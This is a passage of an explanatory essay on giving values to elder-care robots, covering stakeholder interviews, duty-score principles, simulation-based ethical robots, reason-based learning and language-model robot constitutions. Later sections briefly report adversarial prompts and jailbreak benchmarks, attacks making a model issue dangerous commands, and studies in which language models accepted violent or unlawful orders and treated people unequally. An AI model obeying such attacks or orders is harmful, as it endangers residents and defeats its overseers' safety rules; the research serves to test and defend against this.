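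Asking healthy older people is not a reliable way to learn what residents with cognitive impairment value. Vandemeulebroucke, Dierckx de Casterlé and Gastmans (2019), in *The Ethics of Socially Assistive Robots in Aged-Care Settings*, note that older adults tend to imagine someone else as the robot's user, usually a person who is isolated or cognitively impaired, partly to ease their own misgivings. People may accept more for such a person than they would for themselves. It makes sense to ask residents while their impairment is mild and they can still say what they would want later. Turning away from the robot or pushing it aside should also count as an answer. Software that learns values from behaviour could use these signs too, though that would raise other problems.

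Starting from a list of values can also influence which values a study finds. *Positive AI* (2023) cites a critical review of value sensitive design, which found that the method often elicits values inadequately, relies on established values over those of the particular setting, and gives few precise instructions for building values into a design. Critics have long said that the method's own values lean Western and liberal. The HRI Value Compass has the same weakness, as Abbo and colleagues themselves point out, because all 43 papers it draws on were written by researchers working in North America or Western Europe. Asking open questions before showing any cards, as Zhong and Schmiedel did, is a sensible safeguard that takes little effort.

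Some researchers doubt that users can name the relevant values. Abbo and Belpaeme (2023), in *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots*, asked 17 Italians aged 15 to 29 to design a home robot that would respect human values. Many wanted it to clean. Abbo and Belpaeme conclude that people are largely unaware of a possible mismatch between a robot's behaviour and their own values, and that researchers must identify the moral problems. Their results don't quite support this, because the same participants said that a robot should know what to keep secret, knock before entering a room and understand how to break bad news. People seem to find it hard to discuss "value awareness" in general, but much easier to say what a robot should do in a particular situation.

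Even a perfect survey can show only what people value, and they may be wrong. Filming residents in the bath would be wrong even if every care worker in the home approved of it. Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues therefore warn that empirical work risks relativism if it lacks ethical reflection. They also warn that philosophers who ignore empirical work lose touch with the lives they judge. They recommend treating people's intuitions as a source of ethical knowledge and interpreting them in discussion. This seems right for the tensions in a nursing home, provided that the participants also settle whose view counts on which questions. For example, care workers know best how often residents fall, but this gives them no special authority over how much of himself Mr A must show.

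#### What the interviews leave out

In *Social Assistive Robotics*, Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024) make the more basic criticism that the ethics of these robots concentrates on individual users and their interactions with the robot, and so misses political freedom. Their criticism builds on an earlier review, *The ethical issues of social assistive robotics*, in which Pareto Boada, Román Maestre and Torras Genís (2021) found 26 ethical issues in 56 publications and sorted them under well-being, care and justice.

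Pareto and Coeckelbergh distinguish several kinds of freedom. Most writing on care robots deals with freedom from interference, which a robot violates if it blocks Mrs Huber's way, and with self-determination, which it violates if it manipulates her. They add freedom as non-domination, an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order, because he could give one at any time. Similarly, a robot that records Mrs Huber's movements and remarks gives her carers new power over her even if nobody has yet looked at the data. She could be satisfied with the robot, and say so in an interview, and still be less free than before.

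They also ask whether people have real alternatives. Someone may accept a robot only because the alternative is no help at all, and an interviewer would record this as consent. Residents may welcome a robot that helps them dress, but they have no say if the timetable forces everyone to use it every morning. In *Robots in aged care*, Robert Sparrow argues that designers' decisions shape the options older people later choose from.

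Pareto and Coeckelbergh acknowledge that their examples are hypothetical, and the criticism doesn't apply equally to all value studies. Zhong and Schmiedel included relatives and bystanders, and the residents in their study asked for a say in which of the robot's services they would use. A design team can go further within the existing procedure by adding the manufacturer and the home's owner as stakeholders, and by asking who can read the log, who can change the settings and whether a resident can have a nurse instead of the robot.

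But the interviews in Switzerland began with a robot that already had six tasks. Nobody was choosing between the robot and another care worker for the same money, and no value card could have prompted that question. A home that wants its residents' views on that choice has to ask them before it signs the contract.

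## Writing values as duties, rules and reasons

If the residents and staff agree that the robot should respect refusals, protect people's health and keep confidences, an engineer still has to turn these aims into something a program can compute, including what the robot does when they conflict. In *Machine Ethics in Care*, Misselhorn (2024) sorts the ways of doing this into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches.

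In a top-down system, programmers write in a general principle and the software applies it to each case. If the principle is that it is wrong to press someone who has refused, and Mrs Huber has refused, the software infers that asking her again would be wrong. The hard part is applying the principle, because the software must first determine whether "not now, dear" is a refusal.

A bottom-up system learns from many examples of human moral judgements rather than starting with principles. It extends the pattern it learns to new cases, much as a neural network does when recognising faces. Misselhorn considers purely bottom-up systems unsuitable for care because their behaviour is hard to predict or explain.

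In a hybrid system, the designers fix a framework of values, and the system learns how to apply it in a particular setting or for a particular person. The boundaries between types of system are not sharp. For example, Misselhorn calls the best-known work on care robots strongly top-down, although its software derives its principle from examples.

### Scores for duties

That work is by Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher. With Chris Armen they first built Jeremy, an advice program named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. According to Misselhorn, the user rates how pleasant each action would be for each person affected, from −2 to +2, and how likely that effect is (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8). Jeremy multiplies each rating by its likelihood, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total. Suppose that pressing Mrs Huber to go to therapy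 would annoy her (−1, with a likelihood of 0.8) and delight a therapist who likes a full timetable (+2, with a likelihood of 0.5). The total is −0.8 + 1.0 = +0.2, so Jeremy would recommend pressing her over leaving her alone, which scores 0. The Andersons came to doubt utilitarianism as a basis for care robots, partly because it allows this kind of unfairness.

Some researchers have turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a weightier duty overrides it. Ross thought people settle conflicts between duties by intuition, but a robot needs an explicit principle.

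Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give such a principle for a robot that reminds people to take their medicine. Each action gets a score for how far it satisfies (plus) or violates (minus) the duties to avoid harm, to do good and to respect autonomy. To compare two actions, the program subtracts the scores of one from those of the other. Telling an overseer about a refusal is better than not telling if at least one of these conditions holds:

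- **Harm condition:** telling does at least 1 degree better at avoiding harm.
- **Benefit condition:** telling does at least 3 degrees better at doing good.
- **Combined condition:** telling is at most 1 degree worse on harm, at most 3 worse on benefit and at most 1 worse on autonomy.

If Δ stands for each difference, the condition is Δharm ≥ 1, or Δbenefit ≥ 3, or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1).

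In this example, the fetching robot also reminds Mrs Huber to take her medicine, and she refuses. The scores in the table are invented. They use a scale from −2 to +2 and are listed in the order harm avoided, benefit, autonomy.

| Medicine | Accept the refusal | Tell the nurse | Difference | Condition met | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin | 0, −1, +2 | 0, +1, −1 | 0, +2, −3 | None | Accept |
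| Blood pressure tablet | −1, −1, +2 | +1, +1, −1 | +2, +2, −3 | Harm | Tell the nurse |
| Insulin | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | +4, +4, −3 | Harm and benefit | Tell the nurse |

For the vitamin, telling the nurse fails the combined condition because it scores three degrees lower on autonomy than accepting the refusal. Subtracting the other way gives (0, −2, +3), which passes, so the robot accepts her refusal. The Andersons use a narrower scale for reminders, from −1 to +1 for harm and autonomy, but trimming the invented scores to fit it changes none of the verdicts.

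Under this principle, no amount of autonomy can outweigh one degree of harm. If Mrs Huber's wish about the blood pressure tablet counted for ten instead of two, the robot would still tell the nurse. That is defensible when the robot only passes on information, but it would be alarming if the robot could physically restrain her.

The scores also leave out why someone refuses. Misselhorn describes a patient who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds and a nurse who can either accept this or keep trying to persuade the patient. The reported scores are the same as for the blood pressure tablet. A program given only these scores can't distinguish a religious conviction from a bad mood, so whoever assigns them has to make that distinction, for instance by giving the mood less weight under autonomy.

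#### Scores that change with time

The Andersons put a principle of this kind into a Nao, a humanoid robot about 58 centimetres tall. According to *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015), an overseer enters when each medicine is due, the greatest harm from missing it, the greatest benefit from taking it, and how many hours pass before that harm occurs or that benefit is lost. The robot adjusts the scores as time passes. If a tablet is due at eight and the harm difference grows by one degree every two hours, the robot can accept "later" as an answer at half past eight and tell the nurse at ten. This is better than a fixed rule such as calling the nurse after three refusals, which treats insulin and vitamins alike.

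In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) extend the method to seven duties and six actions, including charging the battery, reminding, warning and notifying. In one example, the robot issues a reminder because only this action honours a commitment. At that moment, warning the patient would violate autonomy by one degree, and notifying someone would violate it by two. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) describe versions in simulation and on a real robot in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*.

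### How the program finds the principle

A program called GenEth derives the conditions from cases that ethicists have judged. Anderson and Anderson (2014) explain it with the example of a car whose computer can take over from the driver. In their first two cases, the deciding duties are keeping the car in its lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. Differences run from −2 to +2.

1. The program starts with a condition so loose that every action passes: lane at least −2 and autonomy at least −2.
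2. In the first case, a driver steers round an obstacle into a clear lane. The ethicist says the computer shouldn't take over, which is 2 degrees better for autonomy and no different for the lane. The reverse choice, with autonomy at −2, must therefore fail, so the program raises the autonomy limit to −1.
3. In the second case, a driver keeps drifting out of the lane. The ethicist says the computer should take over, which is 2 better for the lane and 2 worse for autonomy. The reverse choice still passes, so the program raises the lane limit to −1.
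4. Taking over in the second case now fails because of the autonomy limit. The program therefore adds an alternative condition: lane at least +1.

Under the resulting rule, an action is preferable if it scores at least −1 on both duties, or at least +1 on the lane duty. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to supply a missing duty or a finer scale. For example, an ethicist who wanted the robot to report one resident's dizziness but not another's might then realise that only one of them had asked it to keep quiet.

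GenEth tightens its limits only as far as the cases require. This lets a principle cover cases nobody has judged, but it also leaves gaps. An action that is one degree worse than the alternative on harm, three worse on benefit and one worse on autonomy still passes the combined condition for medicine reminders. The alternative passes too, so the program would treat the two as equally good, although the first is worse in every respect. Somebody has to notice this and add a case that rules it out.

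Simply adding up the differences with equal weights would not always give the same verdict as the principle. It does for the vitamin, the tablet and the insulin, whose totals are −1, +1 and +5. But for a medicine with differences of +1, 0 and −3, the total is −2, so the robot would accept the refusal, while under the harm condition it would tell the nurse. Anderson and Anderson report an earlier proof that fixed weights can't capture how the duties relate to one another.

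#### Agreement among five ethicists

To test GenEth's principles, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medicine reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that ethicist, agreement was 95 of 112 answers (85%). Also, 60% of the questions came from cases used to train the system. The result is encouraging for a first test, but it is weak evidence of how the system would handle unfamiliar cases.

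Ethicists disagreed most about whether a health care worker should try again to change a patient's mind, the question the robot faces at Mrs Huber's door. The Andersons hold that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree. They count a majority as a consensus, but a cautious home could take the disagreement as a reason to leave persuasion to nurses.

Misselhorn doubts that ethicists have any authority to decide such matters for other people. Reasonable people weigh the same considerations differently, and leaving residents out of decisions about their own care is paternalistic. Misselhorn also finds the three duties too coarse, because they don't separate physical health from mental well-being or cover privacy and dignity separately. The reminder principle would therefore have no score for Mrs Huber's request that the robot not tell anyone about her dizziness.

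### Simulating each action first

A doctor can say in advance how much harm a missed dose does, but nobody can enter beforehand what will happen if the robot rolls between Mrs Huber and the bathroom door. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, built a robot that predicts such outcomes for itself. About once a second, it goes through four steps:

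1. Its controller proposes several actions, in this case places to walk to.
2. A simulation predicts where the robot and the person will end up after each action.
3. An evaluation module turns each prediction into a single number for how desirable the action is.
4. The robot chooses the best action if it beats the next best by at least 0.2. This margin stops it from switching back and forth because of small measurement errors.

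The simulation calculates the person's safety as 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))), where d is the predicted final distance from the danger in metres. Safety is 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at 50 centimetres. If the person's safety is 0.75 or lower, which happens within about 36 centimetres of the danger, it is the action's score. Above 0.75, the score depends on the robot's own safety and on whether the robot obeys any order.

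This gives the robot the priorities of Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. A robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm, must obey orders unless this breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless this breaks either of the others. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the laws as a convenient demonstration and don't claim they are the right ethics for robots.

They tested the method with two Nao robots, one playing a human and the other the ethical robot, in an arena measuring 3 by 2.5 metres. The researchers designated one of two tables as dangerous. When nobody was at risk and it had no orders, the ethical robot avoided the dangerous table. When the "human" ordered it to go there, it went. When the "human" walked towards the danger, the ethical robot blocked its path, even though this brought it closer to the danger than the "human" got. In the last experiment, the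 ethical robot had orders to go elsewhere, but it stopped the "human" before carrying them out.

The task was easy because the "human" walked in a straight line at 3 centimetres per second, less than half the ethical robot's speed, and always stopped within half a metre of the other robot. A frail resident might instead try to step round the robot and fall. Even if she stopped safely, the robot would have kept her from going where she wanted, and the score doesn't measure that.

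Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that building a good enough model of the human may be the hardest part, although they think a robot with a narrow job needs only a simple one. For Mrs Huber, the model would have to predict what she does after the robot leaves. The demonstration software predicts only one outcome per action, so if the model predicts that she will stay in bed, leaving looks safe, even if there is a one in five chance that she will get up while dizzy.

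In a later version, described in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues made the choice easier to inspect by replacing the single number with rules that people can read and adding a log of the robot's decisions. If every proposed action would leave the human too close to danger, a planner suggests places where the robot could intercept them. The team also used software to check the decision rules against Asimov's laws for every situation the robot could believe it was in. They point out that such a check can't guarantee that the robot does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons given what it believes. The check also can't fix the laws, which give no answer when two people are in danger and the robot can save only one.

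A robot that can predict harm can also cause it more effectively. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) argue in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that building ethical robots necessarily makes it easier to build unethical ones. Reversing the sign of the safety score would make the robot prefer the most dangerous outcome. A buyer should therefore ask who can change the evaluation module and whether the robot records changes to it.

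### Reasons that people can correct

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that its designers attach to outcomes. If a robot's designers reward punctual arrivals and penalise upsetting residents, the robot may learn to upset residents whenever the reward for punctuality exceeds the penalty. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University, keeps reward for the everyday task but adds a separate reasoning unit that works out what the machine is obliged to do.

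Dargasz's example is a robot that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. People sometimes stand on the bridge, and some fall into the river, where they drown unless the robot rescues them. The reasoning unit contains default rules, which link a fact to an obligation that holds unless something more important defeats it. If D stands for "someone is in the water" and B for "someone is on the bridge", the rules are:

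- D → rescue the person
- B → do not push the person off

The thesis builds on the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons. In simplified form, the logic works like this:

1. A rule applies if the fact it starts from is true.
2. An applicable rule is defeated if it conflicts with another applicable rule that has higher priority.
3. The robot's obligations are the conclusions of the applicable rules that remain undefeated.

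If two rules conflict and neither has priority, the logic supports following either of them, but not both. Invented rules for the fetching robot might look like this:

| Fact | Obligation |
|---|---|
| The resident has refused | Don't ask again this morning |
| The resident reports a symptom on the agreed list | Tell the nurse |
| The resident asks for silence | Don't pass the remark on |

Suppose a care home's robot has three duties: to leave residents in peace when they refuse therapy, to report listed symptoms to the nurse, and to keep silent about what residents ask it not to repeat. The home has ranked reporting above silence. If Mrs Huber refuses therapy, says she was dizzy, which is a listed symptom, and asks the robot not to tell the nurse, the robot has to leave her in peace and tell the nurse. If another resident asks it not to mention that she has been crying, which isn't on the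 list, the robot says nothing.

Dargasz enforces prohibitions and positive duties differently. A "shield" can block a forbidden action, such as pushing someone off the bridge, before the robot carries it out. Rescuing someone takes skill, so the robot trains a neural network to do it. In the nursing home, a shield could block a second request, while notifying the nurse would be a task that interrupts the robot's round.

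The robot learns its rules from a "moral judge", which could be a group of the people it affects. If the robot passes a drowning person to deliver a parcel, the judge tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds that rule. The judge can teach it priorities in the same way. This is a natural way for a nurse to correct a robot. By saying "Her dizziness was a reason to call me", the nurse identifies the mistake and gives the robot a reason it can apply in every room. If the nurse instead deducted ten points, the robot would learn only that something went wrong that morning.

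Dargasz built a prototype and tested it in simulated versions of the bridge. The prototype learned its reasons from feedback and acted on the obligations it derived from them. Dargasz compared it with multi-objective reinforcement learning, which treats moral and practical aims as separate rewards, and found the results promising for the reason-based method, though the tests exposed limitations. The judge in these tests was a program with fixed rules, whereas nurses on different shifts will sometimes give conflicting corrections. A home would need to decide whose corrections count before letting the robot learn from them.

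Dargasz also discusses the problem of neglecting consequences and their probabilities. A robot that ranks rescue above not pushing might push someone off the bridge to reach a person in the water, and Dargasz calls this arguably sound moral reasoning. That is hard to accept, because the robot would put a second person at risk of drowning to reach the first. Ranking duties without counting people or estimating probabilities is safe only where the stakes on both sides are fairly predictable.

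### The three methods at Mrs Huber's door

| Problem | Duty scores | Simulation | Reasons with priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties conflict | Limits learned from judged cases decide | Human safety comes first, then orders, then the robot's own safety | The higher-ranked reason wins |
| Nobody foresaw the case | Works if the scores capture what matters | Works if the model of the person still fits | Combines known reasons, but misses new ones until someone corrects it |
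| The robot gets the facts wrong | The scores are wrong | The prediction starts from the wrong place | The right rule may never apply |
| Someone asks for its reason | It can name the condition it met and the cases behind it | The original has only a number, the later version has readable rules | It can name the fact and the rule |

Perception errors are the most serious weakness, because none of the methods corrects them. If the robot hears "busy" instead of "dizzy", the scores show no harm, the simulation doesn't predict a fall and the rule about symptoms doesn't apply. Small measurement errors can matter too. In Vanderelst and Winfield's formula, a person 40 centimetres from danger has a safety of 0.82, but if the robot places them at 30 centimetres, the figure drops to 0.62, below the threshold. Winfield told Elektor, an electronics magazine, that a simulation starting from the current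 state of the world should cope with unknown situations, but that accurate sensing is still a hard problem and a practical ethical robot is a long way off.

In unforeseen cases, a robot can also do the right thing for the wrong reason. Mrs Huber might refuse a mealtime dose of insulin because she hasn't eaten, and then taking it could be dangerous. The duty scores would still make the robot tell the nurse, which is right, but it would give the wrong reason, that missing the dose could harm her. A nurse who believed the robot might then urge her to take it.

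In *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures*, Dignum, Dignum and colleagues think a robot should be able to report its reasons and ask for human help when it can't decide by itself. They also suggest arranging the surroundings so that the robot never faces some dilemmas. For instance, if a nurse visits after every refusal, a misheard word does less damage.

The methods can work together, and Vanderelst and Winfield present simulation as an addition to logical rules, not a replacement. A short list of ranked reasons looks like the best way to control what the fetching robot says and reports, since a nurse can read and correct the list. Simulation is better suited to the robot's movements in the corridor, where distances and speeds matter and its sensors can measure them.

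### A system that learns one person's values

All three methods can apply the same priorities to every resident. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, proposes a hybrid care system that adapts to the person it looks after. The design has four steps:

1. Researchers interview older people about the values that matter to them in care. They organise the answers with the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which asks what people need to be able to do and be in order to live well.
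2. They write everyday scenarios in which these values conflict, such as how soon and how insistently a robot should intervene when someone hasn't moved for a while.
3. Programmers translate the scenarios into a form the software can use.
4. The user chooses between options in the scenarios, and the system builds a profile of which values she ranks highest. It keeps revising the profile as she comments on its decisions.

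The system would check quickly on a user who worries about falling and wait longer before checking on one who values her independence. In duty scores, the cautious user's robot might call for help at a harm difference of 1 and the independent user's robot only at 2. Misselhorn (2024) calls such a system a moral avatar, an extension of the user's own moral character, and argues that it might protect the user's autonomy better than relatives who impose their own views. The user must be able to overrule it at any time.

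This answers the charge of paternalism better than a panel of ethicists does, but a profile can also record a wish formed under pressure. Misselhorn acknowledges that some older people think they don't deserve care because they feel useless. If such a person always chooses the option that causes the least trouble, the system will learn to leave her alone. Misselhorn proposes discussing these attitudes with people in interviews or focus groups rather than simply recording their answers. That helps when researchers choose the values, but someone would also need to talk to each user about her own profile, probably more than once.

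Misselhorn describes a design, not a finished product, and intends it for physically frail people who live at home and can still make basic decisions about their lives. It isn't meant for care homes, where one resident's preferences affect others. If Mrs Huber's profile sets the robot to wait outside her door for twenty minutes, another resident misses the start of therapy. A home could still ask each new resident about a few of the scenarios and give the robot different settings for different rooms. But the home would have to set limits that no profile can change, such as how long the robot may wait and which missed medicines it always reports.

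## Giving values to robots run by language models

Programmers can easily enforce a limit such as a maximum waiting time when they have written every action and sentence in advance. A robot run by a language model writes its own replies and often chooses its own next step. Nobody at the manufacturer has read what it will say when Mrs Huber mentions her dizziness, so the people who want it to treat her well have to shape its behaviour less directly.

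### How a language model runs a robot

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A vision-language model also takes in images. Neither can move a robot by itself. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes an early solution called SayCan. Programmers list the actions a robot can perform, and the language model estimates how likely each one is to advance the task. If the task is to get Mrs Huber to physiotherapy and she is half dressed, "call a carer" should score higher than "drive to the therapy room".

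Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divides the work between two kinds of model. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a reasoning model that watches video, talks to people and plans. It carries out its plans by calling tools, which are functions that developers declare in advance. A tool can be a navigation program or a vision-language-action model, which converts images and instructions into motor commands. The fetching robot's tools might be "drive to", "speak" and "message the nurse". When Mrs Huber asks it not to tell anyone about her dizziness, whether the model calls "message the nurse" matters more than how kindly it words its reply.

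Values can influence this choice in four ways:

| Where values enter | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Habits the model picked up from vast amounts of text | The model's maker |
| Written principles | "Ask before entering a bedroom", placed ahead of every request | The manufacturer or the home |
| Examples | Twenty past cases, each with the response that staff preferred | The manufacturer or the home |
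| Learning about the user | An estimate of how much Mrs Huber minds being hurried | The robot's own software, within limits that people set |

The list of tools is a further safeguard, because a robot with no tool for opening doors won't open a door, whatever its model has learnt.

By late 2026 such models could control far more complicated machines than a robot that fetches things. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) describes a humanoid that responds to a single request by walking to a table, picking up a watering can and putting it in a bin on a low shelf. The version that followed in November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, lets a humanoid step, squat and bend in cluttered rooms. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports a 96% success rate in a pick-and-pack pilot at Mercedes-Benz.

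Judging how far someone has got with a task is still hard for a robot, more so than driving down a corridor. Hansen and Xu's model sorted video frames into five stages of progress with 57.4% accuracy. It was much better at finding the moment when something happened, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second. If these figures carried over to a bedroom, the robot would usually notice when Mrs Huber stood up but often misjudge how much dressing she still had to do.

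### A constitution for robots

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that goes in front of every request to the model. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, let AI models write most of the rules:

1. A vision-language model looks at an ordinary picture from a home or office and proposes a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot.
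2. An image generator makes the change.
3. The vision-language model invents situations for the new picture, good and bad instructions for each, and rules that would prevent the bad ones.
4. Software goes through the rules and adds one to the constitution only if nothing there already covers it and it creates no ethical conflict.
5. A language model thinks of a case in which a rule gives the wrong result and amends the rule to fit. It repeats this several times.
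6. People review and edit the result.

Asimov's first law gives the clearest example of the fifth step. A robot surgeon forbidden to injure humans can't make the first cut of a life-saving operation, so the amended law requires it to minimise harm instead.

Sermanet and colleagues score constitutions with a set of questions called the ASIMOV benchmark. The model receives a constitution, a scene and an instruction, and judges whether the instruction breaks the constitution. The score is the share of answers that match people's judgement of whether the instruction is undesirable. In an adversarial version, the prompt reverses good and bad for the model but still instructs it to follow the constitution, so any remaining agreement with people's judgement should come from the written rules.

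| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement, normal | Agreement, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines called "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The study's headline result of 84.3% is the average of the last row. In normal use, the longest constitution improved on no constitution by only 4.1 points, and the model still disagreed with people about one instruction in eight. The two-line version did slightly better. Long constitutions mainly help when someone has tampered with the model. A nursing home should take tampering seriously but will rarely face it. At six characters a word, the longest constitution would run to about 50,000 words, which no manager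 will check, while the 32 rules would fill about four pages.

Amending the rules doesn't always help. Five rounds of amendment raised the normal score for one set of 32 rules from 79.1% to 86.7%, but ten rounds lowered it for Asimov's laws from 85.1% to 81.5%. Wording also affects the score. A model scored 76.1% with a constitution called "You Decide", which contains no moral rule, but 83.6% when simply asked whether the instruction was undesirable.

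One of the generated constitutions contains rules that can conflict. It requires the robot to respect people's privacy, to obtain consent before acting, and to report potential concerns to the appropriate staff. When Mrs Huber mentions her dizziness and asks the robot to keep it quiet, the first two rules support silence and the third supports telling the nurse. The constitution does not rank the rules, as the priorities in reason-based learning would, so the model's choice might change from one day to the next. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that rules can conflict and leave the problem for future work. A home can resolve this particular conflict by adding a sentence about which symptoms it has agreed with residents to report.

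A model can apply a clear rule correctly in one case and wrongly in a similar one. In a live demonstration, a model viewing a participant's camera feed correctly objected to using a knife on a hand, citing its rule against harming living things. It cited the same rule against cutting an egg, and it objected to cutting a banana because another rule protected fragile objects. Sermanet and colleagues don't count the egg objection as a clear mistake, since some people do object to using animals for food, but the banana objection is harder to defend.

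### Whether the rule governs the action

A model that recognises a forbidden instruction may still carry it out. Sermanet and colleagues therefore propose a separate "safety brain" that would check every command before it reached the robot's motors. They haven't built the full system, but they tested the check on seven driving situations in which attackers had made a model issue a dangerous command. Without a constitution or any special prompting, the checker classified five of the seven correctly, and with some constitutions it caught all seven. This is promising, but with only seven cases, a checker that missed one such command in five would still catch them all about 21% of the time (0.8⁷).

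*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether a model can apply a rule to a scene, using ASIMOV-2.0, a second version of the benchmark. It has 319 written scenarios based on hospital injury reports, 287 generated videos and 164 pictures paired with a physical limit. For example, a robot may lift up to 10 kilograms with one arm and up to 20 with both, and the model has to point to the objects the robot may lift.

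The leading models of September 2025 named the most likely injury in a written scenario with an average accuracy of 92.3%. In the pictures, models broke the limit they had just been given in 38.6% to 75% of cases. When the scenario was a video instead of a text, accuracy in recognising risks fell by 27 points for one leading model and 40 for another. The smaller, faster models that suit a robot's on-board computer generally did worse. Reasoning for longer before answering helped, but a robot about to collide with someone has little time for it.

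A robot given the rule "don't enter unless the resident invites you in" also has to decide whether a nod or a mumble was an invitation. A manufacturer that shows a buyer only the rule, or only the model's correct explanation of it, therefore shows very little about how the robot will apply it. The model's account of its own reasons adds less than it seems to. In *Social Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Abbo, Marchesi and colleagues point out that such an account is just more generated text, and doesn't describe the calculations that led to the answer.

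According to Hansen and Xu, Gemini Robotics ER 2 follows safety instructions better than its predecessor and other leading models, and it stops a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes only when the area is clear. Parada introduces another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks a human for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help is probably the most valuable of these abilities in a nursing home. In November 2026 Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests resistance to prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. EconoTimes reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, resisted 99.5% of such attempts.

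These tests mostly cover bodily injury. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) lists respectful dialogue as one layer of Google DeepMind's approach to safety, alongside collision avoidance, but a robot could pass every test in ASIMOV-2.0 and still tell everyone in the dining room that Mrs Huber has been crying. A buyer can test for this by running the same conversations with a simulated resident, with and without the rule about confidences, and counting the messages the robot sends. If the count doesn't change, the rule has no effect on what the robot does, even if the robot can recite it.

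### Unequal treatment and harmful orders

Azeem and colleagues asked several highly rated language models to make decisions a social robot faces, such as how close to stand to someone, which facial expression to show and whom to help. Every model failed. Models labelled people described as "mute" or "gypsy" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied" or "European". A nursing home's file could easily describe a resident who lost her speech in a stroke as "mute". If the robot's software adds that file to each request it sends the model, the robot may keep its distance from her or discount signs that she is in pain.

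The models also accepted dangerous, violent and unlawful instructions that the researchers phrased in ordinary language. Some involved sexual predation, and others taking away people's mobility aids. The second is an obvious danger in elder care. A tired staff member might tell the robot to remove Mrs Huber's walking frame so that she stays in her room, and a robot that obeyed would help confine her.

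The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well refuse more of these orders, but the researchers' standard applies to models from any year. They treat a system that fails a safety test as unfit for use until someone has found and dealt with the cause. If nobody can show that a general-purpose model is safe in every setting, they suggest checking it thoroughly for one defined setting. This suits the fetching robot, which does six tasks in one building. The home could ask the manufacturer to repeat each test conversation with one word changed, such as the resident's nationality or disability, and to report any difference in what the robot does.

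Bias can start before the language model receives any input. Azeem and colleagues cite audits of the software that social robots use to detect people that found it was more likely to miss women, children and people with darker skin. A robot with this fault would take longer to find some residents, and a fairness rule in its constitution would not correct that.

### Noticing what matters

A robot must recognize that a value is at stake before it can respect it. Abbo, Marchesi and colleagues tested language models on this in 2023 with 20 everyday situations at home, such as a guest asking about the family's finances. Five models and three people each wrote a sentence saying what they would do, and 222 raters scored the answers from 1 to 10 for how much sense they made and how much the raters agreed with them. GPT-4 scored 9.0 for sense and 8.2 for agreement. GPT-4, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM-2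 did about as well as the people. The other two models did worse, including LLaMA-2, whose response to the question about finances was to slap the guest on the nose.

The written scenario in this experiment already mentioned whatever mattered, but a robot has to pick that out from everything else its camera shows. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Vision Language Models as Values Detectors*, made 12 pictures of scenes at home and asked 14 people what, if anything, was relevant in each. Five models answered a similar question three times per picture. For a picture of a man crouched in the shower in tears, one model's answer was that it is important to keep the bathroom clean. The best model matched the most common human answer 42% of the time, and GPT-4o matched it 33% of the time.

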